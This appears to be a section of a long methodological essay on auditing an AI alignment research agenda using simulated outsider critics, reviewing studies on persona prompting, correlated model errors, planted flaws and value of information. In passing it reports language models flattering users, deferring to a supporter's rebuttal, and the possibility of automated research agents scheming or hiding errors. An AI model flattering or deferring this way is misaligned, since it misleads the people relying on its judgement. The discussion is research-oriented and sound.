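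### One critic or several

Many researchers have built systems in which several models criticise a piece of research, and they often report that more critics do better. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) varied the critics one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o-mini propose, criticise and revise ideas on seven topics in AI. They compared each version with a single round in which the same model criticised its own ideas. GPT-4 ranked the proposals from both together, so a version that made no difference would fill half of the top places.

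| Change to the process | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Three critics at once | 41% | 50% |
| Three rounds of criticism | 52% | 50% |
| A critic from another field, such as physics or psychology | 55% | 52% |

Ueda and colleagues recommend three critics and two or three rounds, largely because these produced more varied ideas. The extra critics did not improve the quality of the ideas, and only the specialist critic had a consistent advantage in quality. That result favours outsiders, but the advantage is small, and no person judged the proposals. The experiment also measured the revised ideas rather than the criticism, so exposing a fatal premise would have counted only if it led to a better revision.

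More recent systems have stronger reported results but often have the same weakness. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses several agents to review a paper. It won most of its comparisons on how well it assessed a paper's significance, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developers acknowledge that language-model judges can favour long answers or models from their own family.

A team of agents also uses more computing power than a single one, which could explain its better results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent. With the same number of model calls, they differed by 1.5 percentage points, well within the range of chance. When the team received two to three times as much computing power, they tied at 73.9%. These were practical tasks with a clear measure of success, so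 the result may not apply to criticism. But *PACE* (2026), a review from November, treats the reported advantages of multi-agent systems as untested hypotheses, because the studies it lists used a single benchmark, didn't give both sides the same resources, or had no comparison with agents that work separately.

For a premise audit, it makes sense to run several outsiders in separate conversations and combine their lists. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) set up its reviewers in the same way, with each reading the whole paper from a different expert's viewpoint without seeing the others' comments. The extra computing is negligible compared with the time it takes to read the output. At GiveWell's pace of about four minutes per critique, one list of 25 claims takes an hour and 40 minutes to read, and three lists take five hours. To test whether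 the different outsiders are worth using, an auditor can also ask a model with no assigned role for 75 claims, mix these with the outsiders' claims, and have someone who doesn't know which are which pick out the useful ones.

The person reading the claims should not be told about the actuary's twenty years of experience. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* cites earlier research in which human judges missed planted factual errors and gave too much credit to signs of authority and dense presentation.

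### What newer models can judge

The models in GiveWell's pilot are well out of date, and GiveWell has published no systematic retest. The best recent evidence concerns a different skill, telling good objections from bad ones. Cooper and Oesterheld's team collected objections to 560 short texts on AI risk, philosophy and decision theory, and experts rated how central the disputed point was and how well each objection succeeded.

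In one example from the 2025 version, an argument is presented as deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Three human experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Accepting an objection to the wrong premise, as the model did here, would make an audit unreliable.

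Models have improved since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined the ratings with tests of consistency and decision theory. On the resulting index, the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100, where 0 is random guessing and they think about 91 is the highest achievable score. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues expect the best models to approach the limit on judging arguments in about a year, so the advice against letting a model filter its own list may soon be obsolete.

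Producing good objections may be harder than recognising them. Cooper and colleagues noted in 2025 that the model-written critiques in their collection were disproportionately weak, although they had deliberately included some that were hard for models to judge. Over thousands of cycles, Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair the definition. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

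A high score on judging arguments is also of limited use here. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and both Cooper and Oesterheld work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would be an excellent judge by the standards of people in the field. If those people share a mistaken assumption, the model would learn to give low marks to an objection that exposes it. Whoever filters the list for an alignment agenda should therefore ask at least one person from outside the field to read the objections the model rated lowest.

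## How far a simulated outsider resembles a real one

A simulated actuary can be useful without being lifelike, because a good objection is equally valuable whoever raises it. Resemblance matters when the auditor draws conclusions from what the simulation leaves out. If a real actuary studies the automation plan and sees no problem with how it combines evidence, that should reassure its supporters somewhat. The same verdict from a simulated actuary is less reassuring, because the model may have changed only its vocabulary, been too lenient, imitated a stereotype of an actuary, or repeated what any other model would have written. In alignment, models may also have learned from insiders what outsiders think.

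### An expert's vocabulary

Telling a model that it is an actuary gives it no new knowledge. The instruction makes the model more likely to use actuaries' words, but may or may not lead it to raise their objections. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without an expert role, using 38 roles from cardiologist to software architect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer out of five on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

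| Score | No role | Generic expert | Specialist role matched to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Clarity | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Accuracy | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Average of all six | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The specialists wrote longer answers with more caveats and terminology, and Xiao and colleagues think the gain in depth came largely from this change in style. The gain may be overestimated, because a language-model judge can score jargon as expertise. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model.

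*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks using questions with known answers, so no judge was needed. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert role helped or made no clear difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Matching the expertise to the question hardly mattered, since moving from an unrelated expert to a related one, or from a related one to the right one, added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, had a larger effect and sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. A description of an actuary should therefore cover what the actuary looks for and leave out the name and hobbies.

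Neither experiment measured whether a role changes which objections a model raises. An auditor can find out by running the actuary prompt twice, then once more with a sociologist of work in the actuary's place. The second actuary run is essential because a model's lists differ somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. Someone else then rewrites all the claims in plain words and counts how many the lists share. Suppose the two actuary lists share 15 of their 25 claims. If the actuary and sociologist lists also share 15, the role has changed only the style.

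### Flattery

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) compared the praise in a model's reply with the praise the user's contribution deserved. When a simulated teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". Excessive praise was rare where there was a right answer. Claude praised excessively in 1.3% of its replies on economics but 41.9% on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%. Across all subjects, adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%.

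Evaluating a research agenda is more like moral reasoning than like an economics quiz, so an auditor who asks a model what it thinks of a plan should expect some flattery. Deciding how much praise is too much takes judgement, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about it. Praise also doesn't imply agreement. A model can call a plan brilliant and still list everything wrong with it, in which case the auditor can ignore the compliment.

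It is less clear that models soften the criticism itself. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models generally rated research papers more favourably than human reviewers did. But in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, written by the papers' human reviewers and by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. One of the scientists' most frequent complaints was that the models were too harsh or asked for things beyond the scope of the paper. The difference may lie in the request, since a model can be generous when it gives a mark and still find faults when it has to list them. The actuary prompt requires 25 claims, so the model will produce 25 however many premises the plan rests on.

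*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that every model it tested would faithfully argue either side of an issue when told to advocate it, whatever position the model took by default. When the user asked for advice instead, the models went along less with the user's stated preference, and their own opinions had more influence. A model told to play a skeptic therefore seems likely to do so. But it would argue against a sound plan as readily as a flawed one, so its conviction is not evidence against the plan.

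A simulated skeptic is most likely to give way when the supporter replies to its objection. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it arrived as a follow-up than when they saw both arguments at once. Detailed reasoning swayed them even if its conclusion was wrong. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with people who rated their views before and after reading a few messages, and it gives another reason to distrust a simulated skeptic who ends up satisfied. The supporter can test the skeptic's agreement by pasting the objection and the reply into a new conversation, without saying who wrote which, then repeating this with the order reversed. If the model accepts the reply only in the original conversation, it was probably deferring to the supporter.

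The name on a plan can also affect how a model judges it. The University of Zurich reports that models agreed much less with the same text when researchers falsely attributed it to a person from China. To check for this, the auditor can submit the plan as their own, then as a rival's, then with no author, and compare the objections. The public benchmark *Syco-bench* includes a similar comparison. Its results differ substantially between models, so an auditor who switches models should repeat the check.

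### Caricature

When a prompt describes an outsider in a few sentences, the model fills in the rest from its training data. Much of what people write about a group concerns what sets it apart, so the result can easily be a caricature. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models answered survey questions as people with particular characteristics. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% of the variation among the simulated people. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A simulated sociologist of work will probably complain about exploitation, while a real one might be relaxed about automation and worry mainly about the statistics.

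*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to contradict this. Replacing a simulated respondent's entire demographic identity changed the studied model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Differences in models, prompts and questions may partly explain the conflict, since the biggest exaggerations in *When Synthetic Users Fail* were on questions about politics and identity, where a label strongly suggests an answer. Neither result is encouraging for an audit, because the label either determines the answer or barely affects it. *SimBench* (2025) also found that models were worse at simulating specific groups than at simulating people in general, although it deliberately used questions on which groups differ most.

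A model may also respond to what a text resembles rather than what it means. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a word or two in each. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o mini |
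|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. After the changes, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. All four models are now out of date, and current ones may well notice the difference between shaving somebody and shaming him. But the same mistake would be harder to spot in an audit. If a plan sounds like a famous one but differs from it in one crucial respect, a simulated outsider could raise all the objections that apply to the famous plan.

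An auditor can test whether the model is responding to the plan itself by changing a detail that ought to matter. For example, the auditor could revise the description of the automation plan to say that ten separate teams produce the findings, using unrelated models and methods. A simulated actuary should then give less weight to shared errors. If the list of claims stays the same, the model is reacting to the topic and not to the plan.

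A more direct test is to ask real members of the group whether they recognise their own arguments, as in the ideological Turing test. People imitate their opponents rather well. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which members of each American party posed as members of the other, and Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, reports that people generally describe views they reject quite accurately. There appears to be no published test in which members of a profession or party judge a language model's version of their views. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people guessed whether a person or a model had written the justification for a choice, and were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. However, a model can pass for a human being much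 more easily than for a member of a specific group, such as actuaries.

A small version of the missing test needs only one actuary. The auditor shows them the simulated outsider's list and asks which claims they would have made themselves, which ones no actuary would make, and what is missing. If, within an hour, the actuary adds a premise that the agenda depends on, that is a good reason to recruit a real panel.

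### Several outsiders, similar objections

Three personas run on three companies' models may be less independent than three people, because the companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. The models may therefore fail to identify the same things, much as the agents in the automation plan might.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not provide more variety. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),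 the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough estimate of what the extra models are worth. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If all the errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* forecasts is as good as averaging

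*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models like these could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3.

Unlike a forecast, an audit can use a premise that only one model finds. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An auditor who keeps only the claims that several models make is in effect taking a majority vote, and will discard the unusual claims that were the reason for using several models.

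The best evidence on objections, rather than answers, comes from the 45 scientists' study. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism of the same paper by another. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two models, but in only 3% of pairs from two people. Part of this gap arises because the models wrote about four criticisms each and the people about nine, and longer lists lower the maximum share of pairs that can match. Two reviewers who make the same four points match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two who make the same nine match in 9 of 81 (11%). Even so, the models came close to their maximum, whereas only about a quarter of one person's points turned up in another's review. All three models had the same instructions and no personas, so different roles might have reduced the overlap.

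A model and a person overlapped in only 5% of pairs. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. On this evidence, it makes sense to add one model to a panel of people but not to replace the panel with three models.

It is less certain that models converge on open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replied that the software used to compare answers gives two answers to the same request a high similarity score even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real. Changing the prompt reliably increased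 the variety, however, so taking care to write different outsiders may help somewhat. The outsiders should still work separately, since *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that a discussion among them would produce too much agreement.

Overlap can also make a list look more complete than it is. Suppose two models write 25 claims each and share 20, so the second model found 80% of the first one's claims. If the models search independently, this suggests that the second finds about 80% of all the plan's premises. The total would then be about 31, and the two lists already contain 30. But if both models find the obvious premises and miss the obscure ones, there could be dozens left. A safer measure is the share of a real critic's objections that appear on any of the models' lists.

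### An insider's picture of an outsider

Models have probably trained on alignment writing that includes summaries of the field's critics, often written by people who disagree with them and attach a reply. A model asked for a skeptic of AI safety could easily produce the one from those summaries, who objects, say, that a computer program can't want anything. Supporters of the automation plan have an answer to that, but the skeptic may never ask how reviewers recognise good research. Longino's argument gives reason to doubt that a community can construct a perspective it lacks from its own materials, and a model trained on the field's writing draws partly on those materials.

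Training could also affect how a model weighs the objections it comes up with. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues) found that models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-crafted counterargument, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. If models have picked up the premises behind the automation plan, a simulated outsider may present a good objection weakly or leave it out.

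The label "AI alignment" might lead a model to act out a familiar debate, but the evidence for this is indirect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a model took part in a classic psychology experiment that tests whether people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. The model showed almost no such effect unless the prompt labelled the experiment. One explanation is that it had learned what the experiment is supposed to show and acted it out. The experiment used only one scenario per subject area and did not involve research agendas.

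Vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing one side's political terms with the other's reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. This is a reason to avoid words such as "scheming" and "alignment", as the prompt for the actuary does.

An auditor can look for contamination directly by disguising the plan. In the disguised version, a drug company has automated laboratories certify the next, more capable generation of automated laboratories, and staff hand over more of the work each time. If the same actuary finds premises in this version that it missed in the original, and both versions depend on them, the original's subject matter was probably narrowing its search. Some differences in the results will reflect real differences between the plans. For example, a drug company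 can usually withdraw a bad product, so the premise about discovering mistakes in time is less demanding there.

A stricter test would use a real outsider's criticism that appeared after a model's training data ended. Thornley's objection to the coherence theorems, for example, dates from 2023. A researcher could give a model trained before then the theorems and the claim they are supposed to support, ask it to respond as a decision theorist, and see whether it identifies the mismatch. A failure could just mean that a model that old isn't good enough, so the researcher would also need to test it on a similar, equally difficult mismatch from a field with no such community. If the model caught that one but missed Thornley's, contamination would be a plausible explanation.

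One could reply that models have read the critics too. Thornley's and Großmann's papers are online, and there is far more published sociology and actuarial science than alignment research. Models also don't always adopt the outlook of the field they are judging. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, the most common complaint about the models was that they ignored the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist dismissed this criticism because physicists at CERN normally keep such information internal. The criticism may be a mistake in peer review, but an outsider should raise questions like it in a premise audit.

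This reply is convincing for general expertise. A model may have learned what worries actuaries from actuaries themselves, so the auditor only needs to get it to apply those worries to the plan. The reply is much less convincing for the beliefs of alignment's critics, because the model may draw on insiders' accounts of the critics as well as the critics' own words. Professionals who have never written about alignment might notice what everyone else has missed, but a model has nothing by them on the subject to learn from. An auditor who wants Großmann's view of a plan should give the model Großmann's paper or, preferably, ask him directly.

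## Sorting the objections and fixing what would count as a reason to change

An audit that uses all three kinds of outsider can easily produce a hundred objections. Most of them won't matter, and the agenda's supporters may be tempted to dismiss them all. It therefore helps to agree on how to sort the objections before anyone reads them.

### Four groups

| Group | What belongs in it | Example for the automation plan | What to do |
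|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agenda doesn't make or need the claim under attack | The first agents will decide by themselves whether to deploy their successors | Discard it, but rewrite the description if several critics made the same mistake |
| Known and answered | The team wrote a reply before the audit | Capabilities may jump between generations | Ask an outsider whether the reply is adequate |
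| Known and unanswered | The team had written the objection down but has no reply | Reviewers may not recognise unsound research | Test the premise, or hold the plan with less confidence |
| New | Nothing the team wrote before the audit mentions it | A developer may deploy agents that failed their assessment because a competitor is about to release its own | Check whether the plan needs the premise, then answer the objection or treat it as unanswered |

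The sorting relies on written records because people who hear a good objection easily come to believe they had already thought of it. If a supporter remembers an objection but can't find it in writing, it counts as new.

A new objection can undermine the answer to an old one. For example, the team may have dismissed the objection that capabilities could jump because researchers could hold back a generation they can't align. That answer fails if competition would lead the developer to deploy it anyway. The team should therefore recheck its earlier answers after reading new objections.

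At least two people should sort the list separately, one of them from outside the team. They will probably agree more about whether an objection is correct than about whether it matters. When Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists judge the same criticisms of research papers, the scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But most of the criticisms were correct, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. The scientists agreed only 60% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or not worth making. If one sorter calls an objection trivial and the other calls it fatal, they should discuss it before anyone discards it.

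### Hiding who wrote each objection

The sorters should not know whether a person or a model wrote an objection, since a supporter who distrusts language models may dismiss a good point because a model made it. Removing the names is not enough, because the format can also reveal the source. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the models set out each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, which human reviewers don't normally do. The scientists also had to say which AI reviewers were as good as the best human one, so they evidently knew which reviews came from models, and their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

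Someone who takes no part in the sorting should rewrite every objection in two or three plain sentences, without citations, and shuffle the list. Once the sorters have finished, they can guess where each objection came from. If they do much better than chance, the rewriting has not hidden the sources, and their ratings deserve less trust.

### Planting a flaw

If an audit finds nothing serious, the agenda may be sound or the audit may have been poor. To tell which, the auditor can plant a flaw in a copy of the agenda's description and see whether the outsiders find it. Researchers test AI reviewers of scientific papers in the same way. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors.

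Newer tests are larger. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from fields as different as econometrics and genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant.

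| Benchmark | Papers | Errors the best system found | Errors the worst system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 from eight fields | 72% | 12% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 71% | at most 2% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81% | 2% |

The choice of system matters a lot, and using several helps. All of Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83% between them. But when Litvak ran the same model three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors.

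The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the possibility that the researchers had left some out. Seven errors are few, but the result is worrying for a premise audit because a hidden premise is also missing from the text. The auditor should therefore plant a gap as well as a false statement. The example prompt for the actuary already contains a gap, because it leaves out the step in which developers check that the first agents aren't scheming. An attentive outsider should ask who checked them.

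One planted flaw is too few. An outsider who finds 70% of such flaws will miss a single one 30% of the time, but with three flaws will miss all three less than 3% of the time if the misses are independent. The flaws should also vary in difficulty. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models found nearly everything, so any of them would have looked like a reliable auditor. Someone should also confirm that each planted flaw is a real flaw. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid.

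It makes sense to invent flaws that alignment researchers have not discussed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't find an artificial error by searching online, so finding it shows some ability to read critically. A model that finds a familiar flaw may only be repeating what it has read.

Finding planted flaws doesn't show that a reviewer's other objections are good. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and nobody checked the other comments. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the clear-cut problems reported there were false alarms. But those reports concerned facts, calculations or consistency, which are easier to verify than an objection to a premise.

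### A rival agenda and an opposite premise

The auditor can test whether a model's objections are specific to this plan by giving the same simulated outsider a rival agenda, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal for a treaty against superintelligence. The outsider will raise some objections to both agendas, for example that there may not be enough time. Such an objection may be correct, and may even expose an assumption the whole field shares, but it gives no reason to prefer one agenda to the other.

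Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that the comparison is informative. They ran AI reviewers on machine-learning papers that had done well or badly by measures such as citations, awards and review scores. The best system made an average of 22 comments on the weak papers and 16 on the strong ones. Given one of each, it made more comments on the weak paper 83% of the time. But even the strong papers, some of the most successful in the field, drew many comments, so the number of objections means little without a comparison. Since the prompt fixes the length of the list, the auditor should compare how many objections to each agenda are sorted as new or unanswered.

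The third control reverses the premise. The auditor asks the model, playing the same outsider in two separate conversations, to attack first the claim that errors in different papers are largely independent and then the claim that they are strongly correlated. A model will readily produce arguments for either side, so the auditor should expect objections both times. The control tests whether a sorter who doesn't know the purpose of the exercise finds one set much stronger.

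An objection counts against a premise only if the model is more likely to produce it when the premise is false than when it is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a supporter is 75% confident in a premise. If the model would produce a convincing objection 90% of the time when the premise is false and 80% of the time when it is true, the objection should lower the supporter's confidence only to 73%. If the second figure were 30%, confidence should fall to 50%. Strong objections to both versions can also mean that the truth lies in between, in which case the premise needs rewording. For instance, errors might be shared within one method but not across methods.

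### Models compared with experts

The controls show whether a model's objections respond to the agenda, but not whether they are as good as an expert's. The best models do surprisingly well on scientific papers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36% for the worst. Only 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the best human's, but more of its correct criticisms were significant. The models could make at most five criticisms each, which probably raised their percentages by making them choose. This may partly explain why the useful share was so much lower at GiveWell, which asked for 15.

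Human reviewers still seem to have an advantage in assessing a paper as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues grouped comments by subject and found that people wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those about matters such as novelty. An audit therefore most needs its human panel to criticize the agenda as a whole.

Evidence from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, is similarly mixed. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Pro rate 45 of these papers on the experts' scale. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with a typical expert's, compared with 0.43 between two experts. But the model also rated papers about six points higher out of 100 than the experts did.

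Similar ratings don't imply similar objections. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes individual papers on which a model apparently raised all three of the experts' main criticisms, seven out of eight, or only 40%. These figures come from GPT-5 Pro's own comparison of the two sets of criticisms, which sometimes overstated how well they matched. In one case it reported a 90% match even though the experts had found an error in converting units and the model had criticized the wording of a question. A person should therefore decide whether two objections are the same.

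Scoring a model's list only by how much of it the experts repeat would also be a mistake. According to the project's *Results* chapter, an unmatched criticism may still be relevant, because the comparison covers only the concerns that the evaluation managers put first. This matters even more in a premise audit, since a premise that every expert has overlooked cannot match anything on their lists.

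### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Once the team knows which objections are unanswered, it can look for tests that would settle them. Before running a test, it should write down which result would change the plan and how, because otherwise it will be too easy to explain away a bad result. Suppose the team tries the exercise Bowkis and colleagues proposed, in which agents hide errors in a body of research, and the reviewers miss most of the errors. Supporters could say that the errors were unrealistic, or that next year's agents will help the reviewers. Either might be true. But if they would have welcomed a good result from the same exercise without raising these doubts, they are applying a double standard.

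Scientists deal with this problem by registering their analysis before they see the data. The Unjournal planned to do so in the first three months of its project, to limit its own freedom to choose a convenient analysis later. For the automation plan, the note could be short:

We think it is 60% likely that this plan is worth funding. By 1 June, one team will have agents hide 40 errors in a body of alignment research, and another team will look for them. Before the search begins, a named outsider will decide whether the errors are realistic. If the second team misses more than half, we will lower our estimate to 20%, and agents will do only work that people can check, such as proofs and code.

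The team can still respond to something it didn't foresee, but it has to explain in public why it departed from the note.

### The value of information

A team can't run every test, so it needs to know which ones are likely to change its mind. Suppose that the test in the note has a 30% chance of a bad result, which would lower confidence in the plan from 60% to 20%. The team's average confidence after the test has to equal its confidence now, because otherwise it should already have changed its mind. A good result must therefore raise confidence to

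(0.60 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.54 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. The expected shift is then

0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 17 ≈ 24 percentage points

Many people would say that a bad result would lower their confidence in the plan from 60% to 20%, but that a good one would leave it at 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because their confidence now should equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. If a good result is 70% likely, for example, that average is 48%. They should either be less confident now or let a good result raise their confidence.

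The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, uses a more sophisticated measure. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used it to find cruxes for an adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed about that risk. They call the main question *U* and a possible crux *C*. The value of information is

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

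Here P(*U* | *C*) is the probability of *U* if the answer to the crux is yes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

Forecasters often receive a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The value of information is how much someone expects this score to improve from learning the answer to the crux. For the test in the note, with natural logarithms, it is

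0.30 × 0.335 + 0.70 × 0.066 ≈ 0.147

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of asking an oracle for the answer to the main question. For someone who starts at 60%, the oracle would be worth 0.673, so the test is 22% as informative. By the simpler measure, the test looks half as good, since the oracle would shift confidence by 48 points on average. The two measures differ because the logarithmic one gives extra weight to large shifts. Halving how far the test moves confidence in each direction would halve the expected shift but reduce the value of information to about a quarter.

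Some tests would not change anyone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a participant, alias Eve, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Eve thought there was a 15% chance that AI would be behind at least half of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. But Eve's estimate of extinction risk would be 3% whether or not this happened, so the value of information is zero, however important the cyberattacks might be in themselves.

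Counting how many alignment papers the agents can write in a month would be an equally useless test of the automation plan. Supporters and critics both expect a large number, and the critics object that nobody can tell whether the papers are sound. If a very low number has a 1% chance and would lower confidence to 20%, the expected shift in confidence is only 0.8 points.

A supporter and a critic can disagree about how informative a test is. If the critic thinks a bad result has a 70% chance, the critic will expect the supporter to move by 33 points on average, while the supporter expects 24. Rosenberg and colleagues also make this calculation and suggest that a large difference is an opportunity for a bet.

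A test can also change beliefs without improving decisions. Economists define the value of information as what someone would pay to learn a fact before making a decision (Wilcoxen, *Economic Skills Project*). Suppose the plan gains $10 million if it is worth funding and loses $10 million if it isn't. Funding it at 60% confidence has an expected value of $2 million. If the team runs the test first and funds the plan only after a good result, the expected value is $3.8 million, so the test is worth up to $1.8 million. A test that could move confidence only to 52% or 68% would be worth nothing in this sense, because the team would fund the plan either way.

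Asking people what would change their minds makes it easier to find good tests. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three people with excellent forecasting records to produce 75 questions about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the questions from these interviews with answers due in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That figure comes from only eight forecasters. Like every figure for the value of information, it depends on their predictions of how they would react to the answers, and people don't always change their minds when they said they would.

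## Whether people who hear the objections change their minds

A team can collect good objections, sort them fairly and then carry on as before. Miriam Solomon argued against Longino that criticism often hardens the views it attacks, and several decades of experiments bear on that claim. Most come from management research and social psychology, where small groups discuss business plans, damages claims or job candidates. None of the experiments described here used a research agenda. Two studies of AI risk are closer to alignment, but they measured people's beliefs about catastrophe, not their choice of work.

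### An assigned critic or no critic

Management researchers have mostly compared three ways for groups to make decisions. In the consensus approach, members discuss the problem until they agree. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of attacking the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to propose a rival plan.

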